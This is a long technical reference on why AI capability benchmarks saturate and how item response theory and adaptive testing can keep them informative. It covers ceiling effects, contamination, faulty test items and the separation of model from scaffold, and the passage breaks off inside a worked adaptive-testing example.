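# Capability tests that stay informative as AI models improve: adaptive, generated and open-ended designs

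## Why capability tests stop telling strong models apart

An AI capability test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Researchers call a test a benchmark when many groups run it in the same way. Each question or task is an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model. Companies use them to choose between models, and governments use them to judge whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill.

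A score of this kind has a maximum, and it loses its value as models approach it. Suppose one model fails one item in a hundred and another fails one in a thousand. The second makes a tenth as many errors, which may matter a great deal to anyone who relies on it. On a test of 100 such items, though, the weaker model earns full marks more than a third of the time and the stronger one about nine times in ten, so they will often tie. Psychologists call this loss of measurement at the top of a scale a ceiling effect. A benchmark is saturated when its best models score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. It has then run out of headroom, meaning the range of ability above today's best model that it could still measure. (Ability here is the underlying skill, of which any score is only a sample.)

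A test can lose its headroom between one model and the next. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the hardest network of its kind the institute has built.

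Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The runs are therefore poor evidence about attacks on a defended company. The pass rate is also of little further use for ranking models, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, which doesn't show how close it came, and both later models scored 100%.

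The choice of what to record can matter nearly as much as the difficulty of the task. Time and cost in the same runs still separate the two winners. GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute got more detail from an easier network, The Last Ones, by counting steps as well as complete successes. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

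### Mastery, poor tests and leaked answers

Scores can bunch at the top for different reasons. The models may have mastered the task, the test may be too coarse or too faulty to measure the differences that remain, or the answers may have leaked. A leaderboard looks much the same in each case, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

One model has nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. R&D World reported that people could solve every game, but every leading model tested at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, the model also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

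Even here, the remaining headroom depends on the software around the model. The 99.9% score comes from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Across six levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games test a narrow ability, since their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and it does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence.

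Models can score high on a coarse test without much mastery. *SNIPS*, which tests whether a model can sort requests to a smart-home assistant into seven kinds, is an extreme case. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that 32 of 41 models scored above 80% on it. One of them, BLOOM-7B, is an old and weak model that scored 91.4% on SNIPS but performed very poorly elsewhere.

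A test can also have fewer useful items than its size suggests. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine text and images. The models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Items that nearly every model gets right raise all the scores but do little to separate the models, so a test of 1,000 items may be ranking models on only about half of them. No model solved another 695 items. A manual check found that 27.8% of these were defective, so the number of unsolved items overstates how much room is left for improvement.

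Defects of that kind can keep scores well below 100%, however capable the model. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model's repair works. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes part of this slowdown to faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the automatic tests required an implementation detail the task description never mentioned, and so rejected correct repairs. About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty. If all of them were impossible to pass, a model that solved every other task would score about 84%, roughly 3 points above the best score.

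Some models solved the faulty tasks anyway, and contamination helps explain how. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, reach a model before it is tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for the change that the hidden tests required. Every leading model in OpenAI's check could reproduce the original human repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. The benchmark's top scores therefore reflected a ceiling that was too low and answers that were already in circulation, as well as real skill.

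OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a further audit that found about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the test. Some tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Whatever the reason for each pass, the final part of the increase is hard to attribute to skill.

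### How common is saturation?

To find out how widespread the problem is beyond these single cases, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports. Their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically alike and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example.

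They turn this into a number as follows. Take the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both as fractions. Each carries some error, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ],

where m is the effective number of items. Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is

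S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 when the first and fifth scores are equal, and falls quickly towards 0 as the gap between them outgrows the error. The authors label values below 0.01 "very low", then "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" from there. Saturation is at least "high" when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

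Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, n, whereas the textbook formula uses n itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would look unsaturated almost automatically.

The choice of m can move S from "high" to "very low" on the same scores. Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95% on 1,000 items. The two variance terms are 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which add up to 0.0766. If m is the square root of the number of items, 31.6, the standard error is 0.049 and R is 0.41, so S is about 0.85, or "high". If m is the full 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.0088 and R rises to 2.29, so S is about 0.005, or "very low". The table makes the same comparison for four benchmarks for which the study gives full figures.

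| Test | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with √n (the study's default) | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | practically 0 |

In the worked example, the textbook formula gives the more natural answer when considering only error from the draw of questions. The gap of 2.29 standard errors passes the usual 95% test, so the benchmark separates first place from fifth, though it may not separate first from second. Prompts, software and run-to-run variation also move scores, as the two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 show, and an inflated standard error leaves some room for them. But the square root is a convention that nobody derived from measurements of that variation,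 and the count of 29 depends on it.

The authors' sensitivity check also supports this. When they replaced the square root of n with n itself, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more compressed than another, but weak evidence that any particular share of benchmarks is "saturated".

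The formula also leaves out half of the definition, because it measures the gap between models but not their distance from a ceiling. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling instead. LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, is rated 0.99 for saturation, just below the maximum, although its leading models score about 79%. The paper that proposes the formula attributes this rating to stagnation. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models* uses a cruder rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80%. LiveBench would not count as saturated under that rule.

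Scores can also level off below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to benchmarks of different kinds. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests levelled off well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that readers' tastes differ, and no model can tell from a writing prompt alone exactly what a good answer would be. That may well be right, but inconsistent marking or a weakness that current models share would produce the same pattern.

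### What made a difference, and what did not

Larger tests were less saturated in the study, and size and age were the most consistent predictors of saturation among the properties examined. The finding about size partly follows from the formula, which includes the number of items. A longer test gets a lower index even if the models' scores are identical. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the worked example's scores of 97% and 95% give an S of 0.59, and the label drops from "high" to "moderate". More items do make a comparison more precise, which is a good reason to use them, but the correlation adds little to what the formula already implies.

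Age had a weaker effect on saturation than the paper's abstract suggests. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues note that this trend is not statistically significant on its own. They suspect that developers keep tuning their models to a fixed benchmark until the differences between models shrink, but say their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests may also be easier, since they date from when models were weaker.

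Several popular safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. The 31 benchmarks that require free-text answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed set of options. The 14 that fill in question templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 that do not. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts seemed to hold up better at comparable ages, although the authors warn that age differences complicate that comparison too.

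The result for private test sets has drawn the most attention but deserves the least weight. The study found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those that keep their questions hidden, and it advises test designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Four picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated.

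*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of 47 public models, found that leaked questions mostly raise all the models' scores together. This leaves the gap between first and fifth place, which the index S measures, roughly unchanged. Private questions could therefore serve their main purpose, preventing inflated scores, without affecting S.

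### Four criteria for a lasting test

The cases above suggest four criteria for any design meant to stay informative, and the rest of this reference applies them to each design in turn.

The first consideration is headroom, which is how far above today's best model a test could still measure. Zero Energy had plenty of headroom when GPT-5.6 Sol failed it, but one generation later it had none as measured by pass rate. Unsolved items count towards headroom only if somebody has checked that a correct answer would pass.

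Stability concerns how much a score moves when the model has not changed. A new draw of questions, a second run or different software can all shift the score. If these shifts are larger than the gaps between models, the ranking is mostly noise.

Test scores also need to be comparable from one year to the next. The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro shows how easily that comparability is lost. The best score on the old test was 80.9% and the early score on the new one was 23.3%. The difference between these scores doesn't measure a change in ability, because the tasks differ and no common scale connects them.

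The last criterion is resistance to contamination, or how well scores keep their meaning once questions and answers begin to circulate. It often conflicts with comparability. Replacing the questions every few months limits what a model can have seen, but it also removes the fixed items that would show whether this year's test is harder than last year's. Headroom and stability can conflict too. If a test is filled with very hard items, most models fail nearly all of them, and scores based on so few successes are unstable.

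## Item response theory: one scale for models and questions

An AI model's percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the model. A model that gets 70% on a hard test may well be stronger than one that gets 90% on an easy test. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two influences by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, based on who answered which questions correctly. Examiners use it for tests such as the SAT, an American university entrance exam. AI researchers apply it by treating each AI model as a test-taker.

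### The logistic models

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. Write θ for the test-taker's ability and b for the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

An AI model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 95% of the time when its ability is three units higher.

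The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 82% chance of success if the item's discrimination, a, is 1.5, but only 62% if a is 0.5. The answer to an item with low discrimination therefore gives little information about ability.

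On multiple-choice questions even a weak model sometimes guesses correctly, so the three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

With four options, c is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Some researchers add a fourth parameter, d, which caps the chance of success below 100% to allow for items that even very strong models miss, for instance because the answer key is wrong.

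Extra parameters need more data and may not help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these versions on the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. The statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. A guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, and a stricter criterion never favoured it. On this evidence, the two-parameter model looks like a sensible default, although lucky guesses are more likely on multiple-choice tests than on these benchmarks.

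The scale has no natural unit. It also has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually set the average ability in their sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average of the models in that sample, and the same model will get a different number in another study unless shared items or shared models link the two studies.

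### From an answer pattern to an ability

Suppose that earlier models' answers have already supplied the item parameters, a step known as calibration. The likelihood of a new model's answers is the product of the chances of each separate result:

L(θ) = Π pᵢ^xᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to item i is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model attempts three Rasch items with difficulties 0, 1 and 2, and solves all but the hardest. If its ability θ were 1, its chances of solving them would be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the likelihood of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27. If θ were 3, the model would probably solve the hardest item too, so the likelihood of this pattern would be only 0.23. The likelihood peaks at 0.33 when θ is about 1.8, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's ability.

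For any number of two-parameter items, the peak lies where

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score when each item is weighted by its discrimination. In the Rasch model all the weights are equal, so only the number of correct answers counts. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the converse, that if the total score contains all the information the answers provide about ability, the Rasch model must hold. So anyone who treats a leaderboard's average score as a complete summary of ability is assuming the Rasch model, usually without saying so.

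Under the two-parameter model, two AI models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates if one solved items that discriminate better. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, warns that readers may misinterpret such differences if evaluators do not say which definition of ability they use.

How far to trust an estimate depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. Fisher information measures this, and for a two-parameter item it is

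I(θ) = a² p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. Guessing reduces the information further. For an item with c = 0.25 and ability equal to difficulty, it falls from 0.25a² to 0.15a², a loss of 40%. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1 / √ΣI.

In the example with three items, the total information is 0.58 and the standard error is 1.3, so three answers give only a very imprecise estimate of the model's ability. The formula is approximate and works best with many items. It also assumes the item parameters are known exactly, which is often far from true for AI benchmarks.

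### The ceiling in numbers

These formulas show how a ceiling effect reduces precision. The table describes a test of 100 items, each with a = 1.5 and b = 1.

| Ability θ | Chance of success per item | Expected score out of 100 | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3 | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99.75% | 99.75 | 0.55 | 1.34 |

The standard error is ten times as large at θ = 5 as at θ = 1. IRT can show where a test runs out of headroom, but adding headroom requires harder items. Measuring a model at θ = 5 as precisely as the 100 items measure one at θ = 1 would take about 10,000 items of the same kind, but only 100 items with a difficulty of 5.

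Real benchmarks have looked much like this example. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.

A perfect score causes a worse problem than low precision, because the maximum-likelihood ability is infinite. Every correct answer becomes more likely as θ rises, so the likelihood of an all-correct pattern keeps increasing. In the equation for the peak, all the terms aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) are positive at any finite ability, so they can't add up to zero. Just below full marks, the estimate is finite, but a single answer can change it a lot. On the test in the table, 98 correct answers give an ability of 3.59 and 99 give 4.06, whereas going from 50 to 51 moves the estimate by only 0.03. One error in the answer key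 can therefore lower a strong model's estimate by about half a unit.

Most analysts avoid infinite values by adding a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed before anyone sees the answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the common choice, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also limits each step of the search for the peak to one unit, so that the search doesn't diverge on extreme answer patterns. With this prior, full marks on the example test give an ability of 3.49. With a standard deviation of 2, the same 100 answers give 4.29, a difference that comes entirely from the analyst's assumption. The prior also doesn't separate models with full marks, since they all receive the same estimate.

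Items that no calibrating model solved have the opposite problem. A higher difficulty b always makes the observed failures more likely, so the estimate of b goes to infinity. These items also all have the same record of failures, so the records don't show whether an item is just out of reach of today's models, far beyond them, or impossible because its answer key is wrong.

Researchers often drop these items before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with the same result for all models and items with no valid answers, reducing the set from 5,255 to 5,067. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) dropped 1,685 of about 21,000 items because all the generative models in their sample gave the same answer, which was correct for most of these items. A prior on difficulty lets an analyst keep unsolved items but can't rank them. In *Model or Scaffold?*,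 Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 27 of the 500 tasks that no run had solved. Without other information about the tasks, a prior gives all 27 the same difficulty.

This is a serious limitation for a test meant to last, because the unsolved items are the ones that would measure future models. One possible solution is to predict a task's difficulty from its content. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did this for coding tasks, using the problem description, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. Their predictions of which agents would succeed beat a simple baseline on tasks held back from the analysis. But they chose those tasks at random from existing benchmarks, so the experiment did not test whether their predictions extend to tasks too hard for every current agent.

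### Where the assumptions fail

The likelihood formula assumes that a single ability accounts for how well a model does on all the items. It also assumes independence, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Starting a new conversation for each question doesn't guarantee independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items may depend on some shared factor besides general ability, even if the model remembers nothing from one question to the next. If ten questions all depend on the same obscure fact, the formula counts them as ten pieces of evidence when they amount to about one, so the standard error is about three times too small.

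Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show that a single measure of ability can miss large differences between models. They examined the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, a version of Phi and a version of DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 questions correctly, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right.

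One BBH task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, so both models scored about 50%. A one-dimensional analysis of this task would give them middling abilities, even though always giving the same answer would produce the same results.

Luo and colleagues extended the Rasch model to measure such effects. They added a map of AI models and items, on which a model does better on items closer to it, and a term for each model's tendency to do well when a particular answer is the correct one. When the score excluded this tendency, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th, and the median model moved 61 places.

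The corrected ranking is not necessarily more accurate. In a separate check on 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared a ranking based on option labels (A, B, C and so on) with a reference ranking based on the full text of the answer options. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar correction to the label-based ranking. The study is good evidence that a single number leaves out something systematic, but weaker evidence about what should replace it.

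A single dimension is more clearly inadequate for safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities across their eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a single "safety ability" score would average two opposing tendencies.

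Item parameters can also change with the wording of a question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language versions of the same questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The questions' discriminations had a mean correlation of only 0.103 between versions. The paper attributes this to surface features of each version. Estimation error may also contribute, since discrimination is hard to measure precisely with few test-takers.

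### Many questions, few models

The case for IRT is strongest when test-takers have answered different questions. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated four kinds of evaluation with a known true ranking. When every system had taken every item, plain averages and the two-parameter IRT model both recovered the ranking perfectly. In a simulated comparison of security products with a third of the results missing, the rank correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.81 for plain averages but stayed at 1.00 for IRT.

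The design favoured IRT, because Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model and gave one weak product only easy attacks to detect, while a strong one faced mostly hard attacks. The effect would still occur outside this simulation, since skipping hard items raises any system's plain average.

When all the models on a leaderboard have answered the same items, IRT mostly reproduces the ranking by percentage correct. In the Rasch model, the ranking is exactly the same. Bulut also fitted the two-parameter model to SWE-bench Verified, and its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with the Rasch estimates. With complete data, IRT is therefore useful mainly for its standard errors and for what it shows about the items.

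Exam boards calibrate questions on thousands of people, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and fewer than 100 models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether item estimates are reliable despite this imbalance. They simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

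Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical methods were sometimes impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut notes that 30 test-takers were too few in this study to recover item parameters well. The simulated answers were generated by IRT models, so they met the theory's assumptions exactly. Real data would add the problems that Luo and colleagues describe.

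Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same weakness in real answers. They split their sample of models in half at random, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half, largely because chance had inflated the first estimates. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the figure to 68%. Picking the most discriminating items from a small sample of models partly selects for luck, so it should at least involve such priors.

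Adding test-takers is difficult because asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add an independent examinee. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) make this point and propose using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which carries more information than whether its answer is right or wrong. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved calibration more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. However, many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and models that reason before they answer often have no direct equivalent.

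Another option is to pool results from different groups. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and can store individual answers as well as totals. Pooled records need care, because the same model can look like two different examinees when it is tested with different software. LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for this reason.

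Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the estimation itself with a neural network called PSN-IRT. One part converts an AI model's identity into an ability, and a separate part converts an item's identity into the four parameters a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula combines the ability and parameters into a predicted chance of success, and training adjusts both parts to fit the predictions to the recorded answers. PSN-IRT correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong for 80.0% of the answers held back from training, compared with 70.7% to 72.1% for four older estimators.

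PSN-IRT's advantage in ranking models is much smaller. The researchers split the test data into two parts, ranked the models on each and compared the rankings. PSN-IRT's two rankings agreed perfectly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 1.00, but three of the four older methods reached 0.97. With only 12 models, 0.97 means that one pair out of 66 swapped order. Twelve is also well below the 30 test-takers that proved too few in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, which included this kind of neural estimator.

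The fourth parameter of PSN-IRT, the cap on success, is also hard to interpret. TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, the three hardest benchmarks in the study by average difficulty, also had the lowest average caps. Zhou and colleagues suspect that vague or faulty questions are the cause. But if strong models keep failing an item, a low cap can fit the results as well as a high difficulty, so an item that is simply too hard for all 12 models may look defective. This may also partly explain why so few items had a difficulty above 1. Zhou and colleagues also read unusually high guessing rates as a warning of contamination, although answer options that give the solution away would have the same effect.

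PSN-IRT did help with choosing items. Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information. The resulting ranking of strong models had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with human preferences, compared with 0.24 for a ranking from all the items. These values are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, and the estimates used to select the items came from the same models' answers. In a stricter test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using three quarters of their models and checked the choice on the rest. The chosen items predicted full benchmark scores with less error than random sets of the same size. Choosing informative items can therefore work for new models, at least when the calibration sample is larger. Adaptive testing goes further and chooses items separately for each model.

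### Finding faulty questions

Item statistics can also help find broken questions, which may be their most practical use so far. Strong models should get a sound question right more often than weak ones. If weak models do better, the answer key or the grading may be wrong.

Truong and colleagues show that if the Rasch model holds, all questions should correlate positively with each other and with the total score. They flagged the questions that departed furthest from this pattern, and experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the reviewed questions were faulty.

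The grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" as the answer to a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream. Researchers who reviewed the first 100 questions judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grading. Faults like this can decide how models rank when their scores are near the maximum and differ by only a few questions. An earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

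For such audits, Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes.

Land and Bikel use the four-parameter model to test more directly whether an item's answer key is wrong. They fit each item twice, first assuming that an extremely strong model would always agree with the key, then assuming that it never would. If the second fit explains the models' answers better, the key is probably wrong. When they applied this test to 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled.

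That figure depends on labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, so it measures agreement with AI judges more than with human experts. A far simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, did almost as well at 91.5%, a difference of seven items out of 200. Benchmark maintainers could get most of the benefit by reading the questions where the best models disagree with the key.

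Item statistics can flag sound questions as well as faulty ones. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if it has a wrong key or measures a skill outside the test's intended subject. An audit that pooled all the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues might well flag sound questions from OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse harmful requests tend to fail them. Item statistics are best used to decide what a person should review first, since deleting flagged items automatically could remove questions that measure something new.

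### Separating a model from its scaffold

In tests of coding agents, the examinee is a combination of two things. A language model writes the code, while a scaffold, the software around it, supplies the tools, the instructions and the rules for trying again. Stanford AIMS Lab writes that performance on agent benchmarks depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. A pass rate can't show how much each contributes, but IRT offers a way to estimate it. Ge and colleagues write the ability of an agent as a sum:

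p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)).

They fitted this formula to four coding benchmarks. The same combination of model and scaffold seldom appears on several leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do, which helps to link results across benchmarks. The formula can also predict how an untried combination will perform if its model and scaffold each appear somewhere in the data.

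If a scaffold has been run with only one model, no analysis can separate their contributions to the sum. Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified had run in a single scaffold, so he repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. He also added a term for each pair of model and scaffold, since a scaffold may suit one model better than another. The table breaks down the variation in ability.

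| Runs analysed by Bulut | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The overlapping runs and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, suggest that the model matters much more than the scaffold. But the 35 runs are a small sample, and the 95% interval for the model's share is 54% to 93%. The shares also depend on which models took part. The full set of SWE-bench runs dates from late 2023 to September 2026, and the share of tasks solved ranges from 0.4% to 79.2%, so the model's share is bound to be large. The scaffold could account for much more of the difference among today's leading models, which are closer together. The two set-ups for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the surrounding software can change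 a single model's score.

The contributions don't add up exactly, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in the overlapping runs, 53%, with a scaffold by the company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut's tests reject a purely additive formula on both benchmarks, although the deviation from it is small.

He also used the analysis to predict pass rates for 36 runs whose model and scaffold appeared in the data, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Averaging the same model's results in other scaffolds gave an error of 7.2 points.

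## Adaptive testing: choosing each question from earlier answers

Most questions in a fixed test reveal little about any particular model because they are too easy or too hard for it. Computerised adaptive testing, which is used in nursing and medical licensing exams, asks fewer such questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Two models may then answer different questions, but item response theory (IRT) still places them on one scale.

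### How the algorithm works

An adaptive test draws its questions from a calibrated stock, the item bank. A program runs the test as a loop:

1. It sets the new model's ability to a starting value, usually 0, and gives the model an item of about that difficulty.
2. It updates the ability estimate from all the answers so far.
3. It works out how much information each unused item would provide at that ability, and gives the model the item that would provide the most.
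4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, or until the model has answered a chosen number of items.

In the two-parameter model, step 3 means finding the unused item with the largest a²p(1 − p). If all items discriminate equally, as in the simple version that *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes, this is the item on which the tested model's chance of success is closest to 50%.

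To illustrate the loop, suppose a bank has seven items. Five have a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. The sixth has a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0.7, and the seventh has a discrimination of 0.7 and a difficulty of 0.5. With the standard normal prior, the most likely ability is the θ at which Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) = θ, and the prior adds 1 to the total information.

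| Step | Item given | Chance of success beforehand | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 0, a = 1.5 | 50% | correct | 0.49 | 0.82 |
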